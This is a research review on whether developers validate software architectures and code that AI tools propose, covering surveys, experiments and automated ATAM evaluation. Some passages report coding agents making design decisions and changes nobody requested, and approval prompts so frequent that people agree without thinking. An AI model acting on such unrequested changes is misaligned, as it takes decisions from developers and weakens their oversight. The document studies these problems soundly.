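Even ordinary evaluations can rest on little data. *Generative AI for software architecture* mentions a model that suggested architecture patterns with 70% accuracy. According to *From Requirements to Architecture* (2025), that figure is based on ten answers, seven of them correct.

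### Human interaction is not validation

Most of the studies involved some human interaction with the model. The preprint gives the share as 80% in the text but 85% (39 of 46) in a table. If the table is right, at least 36 studies had human interaction but no validation method.

Esposito and colleagues take the high share as a sign that people observe, validate or add to what the models produce. But their category doesn't separate these activities, and a person can interact with a model a lot without validating anything. In their example, a chat assistant helps novice architects refine design decisions, but a novice may ask it several good questions and still not know which answers are wrong.

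The to-do app's developer could have a similar conversation. They might ask why the agent picked SQLite, hear that it is simple and needs no separate server, and agree. Both statements are true. The developer has reviewed the decision in some sense, and may feel more confident about it, but nobody has mentioned that staff need the app back within a minute of a server failure. To validate the decision, the developer would need to raise that requirement and check the design against it.

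An expert's judgement can be validation too. ATAM consists largely of people talking, and its findings depend on what they know. Unlike people chatting with an agent, ATAM participants write down the needs first and then examine the design against each one.

### Not reported and not done

Esposito and colleagues recorded only what each publication reported, without interpreting it. That is good practice, but it means a blank shows only that the publication did not report the information. They found no architectural modelling language for 74% of the studies and no programming language for 38%, but this does not mean that none of those systems used one. They are less careful to distinguish unreported validation from absent validation when they conclude that most studies "do not explicitly validate" their AI-generated designs.

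The 93% figure is good evidence that formal evaluation was rare, but weaker evidence that nobody checked the designs at all. An ATAM evaluation takes days and produces findings that researchers would want to publish, so if a paper doesn't mention one, the researchers probably didn't do one. Informal checks are easier to leave out. An experienced architect might have looked over the designs and rejected the unworkable ones, and a short paper might not mention it.

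The 93% figure is even weaker evidence about developers. Researchers who ask a model for a design often want to learn what the model can do, and will never run the system. They may have no hospital, security officer or shift change to plan for, so they would have to invent the scenarios for an ATAM, as in the one above. A developer at a real hospital has people to ask and more reason to ask them, but also has deadlines and no journal reviewer demanding an evaluation. The share of developers who skip validation could be higher or lower than 93%, and only studies of developers' own checking, such as experiments and surveys, can narrow it down.

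The review is also too early to include much evidence on today's coding agents. OpenAI's models made up 62% of the models in the set, mostly GPT-4 and older, while Claude and Cursor each appear once. In most of the studies, a person asked a model for advice or a piece of text, whereas today's agents choose a database and build the app around it in one session. Schmid and colleagues' review has the same gap because its data end in March 2025.

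The finding is about published research, which as of early 2025 offered very little evidence on whether architectures suggested by AI meet their quality goals. High scores for similarity or accuracy don't provide that evidence, and a team that adopts an AI-suggested design can't assume that researchers have already tested similar ones.

### What other reviews add

In *Impact and Implications of Generative AI for Enterprise Architects in Agile Environments*, Kooy, Piest and Bemthuis (2025) reduced 1,697 search results to 33 studies. They focused on enterprise architects, who plan systems across a whole organisation, and many of the 33 studies are more about that job than about AI. They did not count validation methods, but they report that studies stress validating AI suggestions before implementing them, and that architects are becoming curators and validators of AI output.

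This is advice for architects and gives little evidence of what they actually do. Kooy and colleagues cite three studies for the importance of validation, one of which they classify as conceptual and the other two as exploratory or qualitative. They also list reasons architects might not follow the advice, including "social loafing", in which people put in less effort because the AI seems to be doing the work, and loss of analytical skill through over-reliance.

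*Artificial Intelligence Support for Software Architecture Practice*, by Bucaioni, Weyssow and colleagues, covers the most studies of any of these reviews. It matches 51 studies of AI in general, not only generative AI, to 17 challenges that practitioners face. The review shows what researchers have tried to do with AI, but it does not provide a second measurement of how often they validated the results. An earlier paper by Bucaioni and Weyssow, *Artificial Intelligence for Software Architecture*, describes the same number of uses (14) and AI-specific challenges (six). It is probably a first version of the same review, so the two should count as one.

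These reviews all draw on a small field, and some studies appear in more than one, so agreement between the reviews is not independent confirmation.

### Using AI to do the evaluation

Schmid and colleagues found no articles in which a language model evaluated an architecture's qualities. Researchers have since begun to try this, and it could make validation easy enough to do routinely.

Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, gave Microsoft Copilot the ATAM reports of nine groups of students, and discarded two groups because their scenarios were poor. For the other seven, Copilot always suggested more tradeoffs than the students did, and usually more risks and sensitivity points. Several student groups had named the database as a sensitivity point, and Copilot added others such as caching and authentication. Capilla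 and colleagues conclude that Copilot's results were mostly better and more accurate. The longer lists don't by themselves show greater accuracy, because some of the extra tradeoffs concerned cost and usability, which the students had been told to ignore, and the researchers had not yet sorted the extra risks by severity.

Kakran and colleagues automated both ATAM and SAAM. They first searched for published evaluations done by people, to compare with the automated ones. Of 334 search results, they could use only 39 (18 for ATAM and 21 for SAAM), because the rest did not meet criteria such as describing the architecture and listing the findings in enough detail. Published evaluations that other researchers can reuse are evidently scarce, with or without AI.

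Four agents then played the parts of a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team. They worked on a shared document and could reject each other's proposals. For example, the architect would send back a scenario from the manager if it conflicted with a recorded constraint. The finished reports scored 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness. Each evaluation took under five minutes and cost less than fifty cents, whereas Kakran and colleagues say people take weeks. At that price, researchers who generate architectures could easily add a first round of evaluation.

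The agents had help that a developer with a new app would lack. They worked from tidy summaries of systems that people had already described well enough to evaluate, and their training data may have included some of the published evaluations. The lower score for completeness matters because leaving out one scenario can mean missing the only serious risk.

In a human ATAM, the customer can supply a need that nobody had written down, whereas the customer agent can only use the description it has. If the hospital's description doesn't mention how quickly staff need the app back after a failure, the agent has to leave the question open or make up an answer. The evaluation may then approve SQLite for the same reason the coding agent chose it.

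## Experiments and observed sessions: how closely developers check what the AI proposes

Researchers have studied how programmers check an AI's work in several experiments and observed sessions, mostly on small coding tasks. Similar research in other fields is older and larger, and gives some idea of what to expect.

### Automation bias in other fields

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, people make two kinds of error with automated systems in settings such as aviation. They overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they follow the system's advice when it is wrong. How strong these tendencies are seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

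*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but the researchers had written the suggestions by hand. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one.

Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Unsuitable architectural decisions mostly resemble this last group. SQLite may suit a personal to-do app but not a hospital's, and a developer would notice this only by comparing it with what the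 hospital needs.

Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This small extra task made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Starting with three wrong suggestions made no clear difference to later answers, and neither did offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. People who liked AI accepted more errors, but the researchers surveyed fewer than half the participants about their attitudes and couldn't assign those attitudes at random.

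Paid participants checking emissions tables have little reason to care about the answer, so professionals might do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Studies with a similar set-up that did find automation bias had much weaker evidence for it. But experts can still be misled. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 76% for people recruited online. A control group without AI made fewer of these mistakes.

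### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, obviously broken code for another, and, for the remaining one, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

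One task was to add up members' charges. The agent's code left refunds out of the total when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would give $50.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) and submitted the other 43 unfixed, an overreliance rate of about 61%. The rate falls to about 55% without the four cases in which they noticed the defect but failed to repair it. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

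In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one before accepting the code, but often it could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they misread it.

Participants did better in the second round, although they were no more likely to do extra checks.

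| Stage reached with a silent defect | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. One participant, after failing a task that had seemed fine, suspected that the questions contained a trap and checked more thoroughly. Developers seldom find out so quickly what they missed, so the first round is probably closer to ordinary work.

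A visible failure restored closer checking only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Some tasks were also far harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The 39% figure is an imperfect baseline because everyone had already met a visible failure by the second round.

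If the pattern is real, it offers little protection against bad architectural decisions, because an agent tends to choose the database at the start of a project, before anything has failed.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on the defects they fixed as on the ones they missed, no doubt partly because repairs take time.

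Each task was a single function inside code that the researchers supplied, so none of them involved architecture. The attendance task came closest to a design choice. The agent kept one list of members it had already seen instead of a separate list for each class, so anyone who attended two classes disappeared from one of the rosters. Only 3 of 12 participants fixed it. A short test would have exposed this fault, and a developer could have repaired it without touching the rest of the program, but neither is true of a poor choice of database.

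### What "48.8% biased" means

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals without planting any errors. Each participant spent an hour working on their own or open-source projects, using AI tools of their choice and thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, each a step towards a single goal, such as editing some code or writing a prompt. They judged 983 of these actions (48.8%) to be biased.

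To decide what counted as biased, the researchers started with 239 named biases from an earlier review and a Wikipedia list. With a cognitive psychologist, they narrowed these to 90 that could affect a developer using AI, and sorted them into 15 categories. Two researchers then labeled the actions with any category that fitted what the participant had done and said. They discussed the labels until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how often they would have agreed working separately.

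The label describes the reasoning the researchers inferred and does not mean the result was wrong. The "humanization" category, for example, included saying "thank you" to the AI.

Zhou and colleagues' abstract misdescribes another of their figures when it says that interactions with AI "account for 56.4% of these biased actions". The first row of this table is based on counts from their results section, and the other rows are calculated from the totals.

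| | Biased | Not biased | Total | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions involving AI | 456 | 352 | 808 | 56.4% |
| Other actions | 527 | 678 | 1,205 | 43.7% |
| All actions | 983 | 1,030 | 2,013 | 48.8% |

Of the AI-related actions, 56.4% were biased, and these made up 46.4% of all biased actions (456 of 983).

The researchers found the gap between 56.4% and 43.7% highly significant, but their test treats the 2,013 actions as independent, even though they came from only 14 people. One developer with a strong habit could contribute dozens of biased actions. People may also use AI for the parts of a job where they would have cut corners anyway.

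The category closest to overreliance is "suggester preference", which means favouring an automated source without evidence that it is better. It applied to 12.6% of the AI-related actions, though none of these percentages is a rate of overreliance. "Instant gratification" was more common, at 19.3%. For example, one participant pasted in styling code from ChatGPT while unsure that it would work, and it overwrote the existing styles and broke the page.

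The labels were also a poor predictor of which actions developers would later reverse. Developers reversed 29.8% of the AI-related actions labelled biased and about 29% of those labelled unbiased. When the researchers applied an older list of ten categories, they classed 47.1% of all actions as biased, compared with 45.7% in an earlier study of programmers working without language models. The people and projects differed, but the similar rates give little reason to think that AI made developers' reasoning much worse overall.

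Architecture came up only incidentally. One participant accepted the charting library ChatGPT suggested because they already had it in mind and thought it was popular. Another was working on the structure of a database. A third was building a web dashboard and pasted in a complete solution without reviewing it. When it failed, the participant switched to a different AI tool and kept pasting in code until a version ran without errors, about seven minutes later. Nobody assessed whether the dashboard's design suited its purpose, and the researchers had no list of requirements to judge it against.

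### Evidence that developers do check

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, a study of 76 developers, most of them recruited from university classes. The developers had 25 minutes for a Python task that used GitHub's API or a Java task that used a MySQL database. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant they liked, and 14 worked without one. Afterwards the participants watched recordings of their screens and labelled what they had been doing and why.

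Wu and colleagues describe a "trust but verify" pattern, in which developers treat AI suggestions as drafts to try out and revise. One participant searched Google to check a link from ChatGPT, and the link was correct. Compared with participants working without AI, AI users spent about 7 percentage points more of their labelled intervals evaluating suggestions and about 10 points more running code, but about 15 points less on reading and comprehension. The first difference is unsurprising, since people without an assistant have fewer suggestions to evaluate. The groups also differed from the start, because the researchers put people who rarely or never programmed with AI in the group without it.

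Many errors remained after the checking. Of the 62 AI users, 32 finished every part of their task, but only 10 of them got every part right. The AI users still did better than the group without AI, in which nobody finished, and a longer session might have given them time to find their mistakes.

For architecture, the order of work may matter more than the amount of checking. Wu and colleagues characterise "trust but verify" by a sequence in which developers understand the context, implement code, and then design or plan new code. This sequence has no separate verification step and puts design after implementation. A developer who works this way starts planning with the assistant's structure already in place, and may ask only how to improve it. The sequence may not be typical, though, because the researchers' software reported any pattern that met a 10% threshold. The tasks also specified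 the database and the outside service, so the study didn't test whether participants would accept a poor choice of either.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks closer to an architectural concern. Each of 44 professional developers wrote one piece of security code with GitHub Copilot and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail account. Insecure code for either task can appear to work perfectly.

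Copilot helped participants write code that worked, but it did not significantly improve how securely they used the interfaces. Mousavi and colleagues had told all participants that their code would be evaluated for security, yet only two mentioned security in their prompts, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later wrote prompts aimed at security, Copilot corrected only some of the faults. This version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the quality of its code is less informative than the participants' failure to ask for secure code.

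The developer of the to-do app could easily make the same omission with the thirty-day login token. But the researchers had chosen the interfaces in advance, so the experiment tested how people implement a security decision, not how they make one. Earlier experiments on AI and security also had conflicting results. Of three that Mousavi and colleagues review, one found that code written with AI was less secure, one found that critical faults increased by less than 10%, and one found an improvement only on complex tasks.

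### Whether the next developer has more trouble

Poor checking does little harm if the code is good anyway. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested the quality of AI-assisted code by having other developers extend it. First, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 of them with AI and 37 without. Then 75 new participants were each given one of these solutions at random and asked to add to it without AI. Of all 151 participants, 95% were professional developers.

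In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for AI users. The second group took about the same time, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original author had used AI. This suggests that AI users saved time without making the code obviously harder for the next person to work with.

The trial by Borg and colleagues was too small to rule out a modest burden. It had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference, in which the group averages were 0.66 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.66). The chance fell to 57% for a medium difference (*d* = 0.5) and 17% for a small one (*d* = 0.2). The researchers also assigned participants in the first phase to AI according to the participants' existing preferences rather than at random, so differences between the two groups could have hidden any harm from AI.

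The trial is weaker evidence about architecture. The application already existed, so its main structure was settled before anyone used AI. Only solutions that passed acceptance tests counted as valid starting points for the second phase. The quality score penalised faults within files, such as deeply nested code, so a system could score well while depending on the wrong database. The researchers ran the trial in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent.

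### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment that gives developers a flawed architectural proposal from an AI and measures how many accept it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) is a related study of a course that let software engineering students use AI for implementation but encouraged them to rely on the course material for architecture. Some students came to depend on AI as deadlines approached, and one admitted to probably not registering how often it was wrong. The evidence comes from focus groups, so the study did not plant a flaw or measure how many students accepted it. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), an experiment with both students and practitioners, suggests that testing developers with flawed AI proposals would be practical.

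The two versions of the to-do app could supply the basis for the missing experiment:

1. The researchers write one brief for a personal app and one for a hospital with forty thousand staff. Each states the needs that matter, such as recovery within a minute of a server failure.
2. They prepare one working app that contains twelve architectural decisions and passes all its tests. Four decisions are unsuitable for the hospital, including SQLite. A different four are unsuitable for the personal app, perhaps because they require several servers that one user would have to pay for and maintain.
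3. Experts confirm these judgements beforehand by analysis and trial. For the hospital, that would include switching off the server and timing the recovery.
4. Professional developers receive one brief at random. Some get the app as an agent's proposal and decide what to keep. A control group makes the same twelve decisions without seeing it.
5. At the end, those who saw the app list the decisions they think the agent made.

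The same choice is right for one brief and wrong for the other, so a developer who distrusts SQLite regardless of the brief would gain nothing overall. The final step would separate people who considered a decision and misjudged it from people who never noticed it. That would test Konrad and colleagues' claim that almost no one reviews these choices as architectural decisions.

The control group is necessary because some developers would have chosen SQLite for the hospital anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a calculation that allows for this:

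acceptance = (disagreement without AI − disagreement with AI) ÷ disagreement without AI

Disagreement is the share of people whose decision differs from the AI's. Suppose the agent proposes SQLite, which is unsuitable, and 28% of the people who see the proposal choose something else, compared with 70% of the control group. Overreliance is then 72%, the share of people who saw the proposal and chose SQLite. The acceptance rate is (70 − 28) ÷ 70, or 60%, which estimates the share of people who went along with the agent among those who would otherwise have chosen differently.

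A simpler alternative is to ask each developer for a decision before showing them the agent's proposal, which Raees and Papangelis describe as a Judge-Advisor System. This directly records how each developer's decision changes. But it also prompts developers to think about the database before they see the proposal, which an agent that builds the whole app in one session doesn't do.

The eight sound decisions matter as much as the four unsound ones, because if researchers planted only flawed proposals, a warning that made developers reject everything would look like a success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice that was correct 75% of the time, participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Since most of the advice was correct, a rejection was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. Changing the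 interface affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Participants would probably also become suspicious if every proposal were flawed, as one did in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round.

If each person judged one unsound decision, the experiment would need about 97 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 40%, for example after a training session. If each person judged four, with a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers, it would need only about 46 per group. That is about 92 people in total, roughly twice as many as Mousavi and colleagues had.

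The task would be closer to real projects if, for half the participants, the researchers left the recovery time out of the hospital brief and had someone play the customer, who would give the figure only if asked. The researchers could then distinguish developers who accept SQLite without checking it against a recovery time they were given from developers who never ask for the figure. A better checklist for reviewing the agent's code might not help the second group.

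## Surveys, interviews and focus groups: what developers and architects say they check

Surveys and interviews can cover real projects that last for months, which short experiments can't. But they record what people say about their checking, not how well they do it. Most developers say they check AI-written code. There is much less evidence about whether they check designs, partly because few researchers have asked.

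### Answers about code

The largest 2026 survey with a question on trust appears to be Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses. Of the respondents, 14,304 chose a statement about how far they trust AI output at work.

| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
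| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers to report that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI, up from 31% in 2025, but the two surveys asked different questions. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports that the 2025 survey measured trust in the accuracy of AI output. In 2026, a sceptic who verifies everything could choose the first statement in the list. The sample is also not random, because people who often use Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, according to Our World in Data.

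Trusting what you can easily verify is a sensible rule for code, but it is harder to apply to design. The developer of the to-do app can confirm in a minute that the login works, but needs much longer to find out whether SQLite suits a hospital. Two developers who chose the same survey answer could therefore disagree about whether to trust the agent's choice of database. One who followed the rule strictly would not trust it, while one who took a working login as proof that the whole app was sound would.

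In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about checking. Technical debt means shortcuts in software that make later changes harder. They surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. They recruited people through social media and professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions or a lot of experience with AI.

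Of the 137 respondents, 93.4% used AI several times a day. While 44.5% said they mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code, only 2.9% chose "completely". Most (89.8%) said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. Reading the code was the most common method (78.1%), followed by running automated tests (46.0%). About a third (32.8%) used peer review.

Some people described checking less. One interviewee, a developer with one or two years of experience, said they sometimes pushed AI-generated code into a project without adequate review, and that "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot". A survey respondent had pushed unreviewed code because of a deadline. Another developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't looked at every file. A fourth tried to check a project they had built with unfamiliar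 technology, but could only check how it behaved because they couldn't judge the code.

A Finnish project should eventually show in more detail how professionals check AI-generated code. For *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) collected 163 survey responses between December 2025 and February 2026, including 15 from software architects. Their paper is a registered report, so they published the plan before carrying out the main study. So far they have reported who responded and what they asked, but not the answers about validation, including 51 people's explanations of whether they validate AI-generated code differently from human-written code.

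The next planned stage is to interview 20 to 50 professionals. Some interviews will use "laddering", in which the interviewer keeps asking why. For example, a developer who avoids using AI to review AI-generated code might first say that using AI this way would make them less aware of what the code does, and eventually say that professional integrity matters to them.

The Finnish questionnaire defined validation as any behaviour meant to increase the user's confidence that the code matches their intent. This is broader than validating an architecture, since a quick read of the code could count.

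### Answers about design

Among Jahan and colleagues' respondents, 68.6% agreed that AI-generated solutions may harm a system's architecture in the long run, and 53.3% said they had experienced inconsistent architecture patterns in AI-generated code. Of the 118 people who described how AI had reduced technical debt or improved quality, 18 mentioned architecture design.

The survey had no question on how often people check architectural decisions. When the 20 interviewees were asked how they decide that AI-generated changes are good enough to keep, 14 described testing the code and 9 described checking that it was consistent with the architecture. Others may check consistency without having mentioned it. The check is also limited, because a new project has no existing architecture to compare the code with.

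Eleven of the 20 reviewed or refined the agent's plan before it wrote any code, which is a good time to catch a design decision. Without that step, the agent may make decisions the developer never meant to leave to it. One interviewee described an AI tool that built a whole subscription tier system without asking what the free tier should include.

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) report what Microsoft developers do and don't want to delegate to AI. They emailed 8,000 developers in July 2025 and kept 860 valid responses. For each type of work, respondents could write where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. They received 353 substantive sets of answers about development and 223 about design and planning.

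Half of those who wrote about development (50.1%) wanted help with clearing technical debt. They were willing to let AI write the changes, as long as each was small enough for a person to review and the tool asked before restructuring anything. In design, 27.8% wanted a tool that would propose and compare architectures, and 20.6% wanted one that would look for gaps and risks in an existing design. But they wanted to make the final architectural decision themselves. One wrote that this was "the part that people should be accountable for". The percentages don't measure how many refused to delegate that decision.

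Choudhuri and colleagues argue that these limits reflect accountability and professional identity rather than doubts about AI's ability, and so are unlikely to change just because models improve. This prediction is based on one survey at one company. The researchers used three language models to sort the answers, although people approved the categories and spot-checked the results.

These developers would let AI write code that they check afterwards, but they want to make design decisions themselves. A coding agent, however, makes design decisions as it writes code. A request to "add a login", for example, requires deciding how long a login token lasts and whether it can be cancelled. A developer who wants to keep control of the architecture can still leave such decisions to the agent by treating the request as ordinary coding.

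### Checking in proportion to what is at stake

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion about AI and architecture that van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led with 22 people at a software conference in July 2026. Not all were practising architects. Of the 18 who completed a questionnaire, 12 had academic jobs, and the median experience in architecture was five years. The researchers didn't track who said what, so they can't say how many people held each view.

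Participants mostly thought of AI as a junior colleague or a subcontractor. They agreed that people should check its proposals in proportion to "criticality", which combines uncertainty with how hard the decision would be to change later. One participant would accept things they didn't fully understand if they estimated that any damage would be limited. Participants ran experiments for decisions with serious consequences. One participant became more nervous close to production, when there might be "10 million users in a database".

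Checking more closely when the stakes are higher is a reasonable way to use limited time. Architectural decisions are hard to change, so in principle they should get the most attention. But someone has to judge the stakes before deciding how closely to look, and a change that seems routine can contain an important decision.

Suppose the hospital's developer asks the agent to email staff when a task is due. The agent connects the app to an outside email service and puts the full text of each task in the message. Some tasks contain patients' names, so the hospital is now sending medical information to another company. The developer thinks of the emails as a minor feature, checks that one arrives, and approves the change.

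Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Over a year, ten consequential decisions reach the developer, five in changes that look important and five in changes that look routine. The developer examines 95% of the first group and 20% of the second:

decisions examined = (0.95 × 5) + (0.20 × 5) = 5.75

The developer misses 4.25 of the ten on average, and 4 of those are in routine-looking changes. Examining every important-looking change would catch only another 0.25, so the developer would gain far more from getting better at recognising which changes are important.

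Developers notice some unexpected changes. All 20 of Jahan and colleagues' interviewees described AI making changes they hadn't asked for. One found an unexplained modification while testing and reviewing an upgrade to a web-design library. But the interviewers had asked for an example of such a change, and interviewees couldn't describe changes they had missed, so the result doesn't show how often unrequested changes occur.

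Asking people to approve each action may not solve the problem. Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. This is the researchers' interpretation of the discussion, and they didn't measure it. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey of 1,100 people, 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. Like the hospital's developer, these people have a chance to check, but the figures don't measure how carefully they use it.

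Participants in the focus group suggested that an architect may not need to understand the inside of a component if it is well contained and people can measure its behaviour from outside. Containment limits the damage from a bad decision within the component, but it helps less when the decision concerns what passes between components, such as the patients' names in the emails. The proportional rule can work when people recognise that they are making a decision. When they don't, the team needs a warning that doesn't depend on the developer's first impression, such as an alert whenever a change adds an outside service.

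### Reviewing code that its author does not understand

The comparison with a junior colleague also fails when a reviewer needs to know the reasons for a decision. A junior who chose a database can usually explain the choice, but a developer who submits an agent's work may not know why the agent made it. In Jahan and colleagues' interviews, 16 of 20 people reported difficulty recovering the reasons behind AI-generated code.

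Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, found many complaints about AI-generated code in 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News. One reviewer asked the people submitting a change whether they knew what the code did. They didn't, and the change wasn't approved. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A third poster's team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day.

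Some of the problems were serious, such as a pull request in which AI-written code skipped most of the user permission checks. A reviewer who can't get an explanation has to work out from the code alone whether a change like that was deliberate. This takes longer than asking the author, and the reviewer may not know what the system needs.

The posts can't show how common these problems are. Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "AI slop", so they mostly found critics, and they excluded a discussion that focused on successful use of AI. Their data end in September 2025. They point out that people posting online aren't trying to give a researcher an acceptable answer, which is an advantage over surveys. But people who post online have an audience too, and a story about a terrible pull request probably attracts more attention than one about an uneventful review.

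### Why self-reports may overstate checking

Developers often complain online that other people don't check, whereas survey questions are usually about the respondent's own habits. People asked "How often do you verify AI-generated code before using it?" can easily tell which answer sounds responsible. In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 89.8% of respondents said they verified such code always or often, but 63.5% agreed that developers may use it without proper testing, and 47.4% had seen the quality of code review fall. These answers can all be true, since a few careless developers can affect a whole team, but they would also be expected if people judged themselves more kindly than their colleagues.

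Two other results that seem to conflict may be consistent. In a question about methods, 10.2% selected "rarely validate", although only 3.6% had said that they rarely or never verified code. Another 6.6% had said "sometimes", which brings the total to 10.2%, so the same 14 people could have given both sets of answers.

The word "verify" is a bigger problem because it can mean anything from a quick read to a test against every requirement. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants nearly always did some extra checking, so most could truthfully have said that they verified the code, but they fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

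People can also misjudge their own work. Vella and Blincoe cite a trial in which developers estimated that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. The trial was small and measured speed, not checking, but it is a reason to be careful with self-reports. Vella and Blincoe's own study also relies on self-reports. They surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and found a modest shift in perceived effort from creating software to verifying it. This doesn't show whether the engineers caught more errors.

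For architectural decisions, the most serious problem is that people can't report the ones they never noticed. A researcher could get more accurate answers by asking about a particular case: "What was the last database or outside service that an AI tool added to your project? Who decided to use it, and what did they check first?" An answer of "I don't know" would also be useful.

Self-reports can also understate checking. A developer whose project runs automated tests on every change might forget to mention them, because running them takes no effort.

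### Why heavy use with low trust is not overreliance

In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 93.4% of respondents used AI several times a day and 55.5% did not mostly or completely trust unmodified AI-generated code. The two groups must overlap:

minimum overlap = 93.4% + 55.5% − 100% = 48.9%

So about half or more of the respondents used AI heavily without much trust in its unmodified code. None of these surveys can measure overreliance, because none recorded which suggestions were unsound.

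Low trust may lead a person to check. A developer who distrusts an agent might still ask it for 100 design proposals, 20 of them unsound, and reject those 20. Their overreliance is zero. A colleague who trusts the agent might ask for only ten proposals, two of them unsound, and accept all ten. The colleague's overreliance is 100%, even though they use the agent much less.

Heavy use can also be sensible if people choose suitable tasks. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 67% of respondents who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, where they are more likely to spot a bad suggestion. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

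Architects may show the same combination of heavy use and caution. In the April survey, they used agents more than developers did, and 80% of them agreed that accuracy was a concern, compared with 61% of full-stack developers. The published percentages would fit a group of as few as 27 architects, so the difference may not mean much. The percentages also don't show what the architects did about their concern. Some may have checked every proposal carefully, while others may have lacked the time, like the respondent in Bangladesh who pushed unreviewed code to meet a deadline.

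## Repository mining: whether software architecture gets worse after teams adopt coding agents

Surveys rely on developers' memories and miss decisions that developers never noticed. Repository mining can look for harm in the code itself, by analysing the version histories of many projects at once. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, used it to estimate how agents affect architecture. In established Java projects, code grew faster after developers adopted agents, but the number of structural faults barely changed. Studies of code quality have found more damage, although their results depend partly on how the researchers analysed the data.

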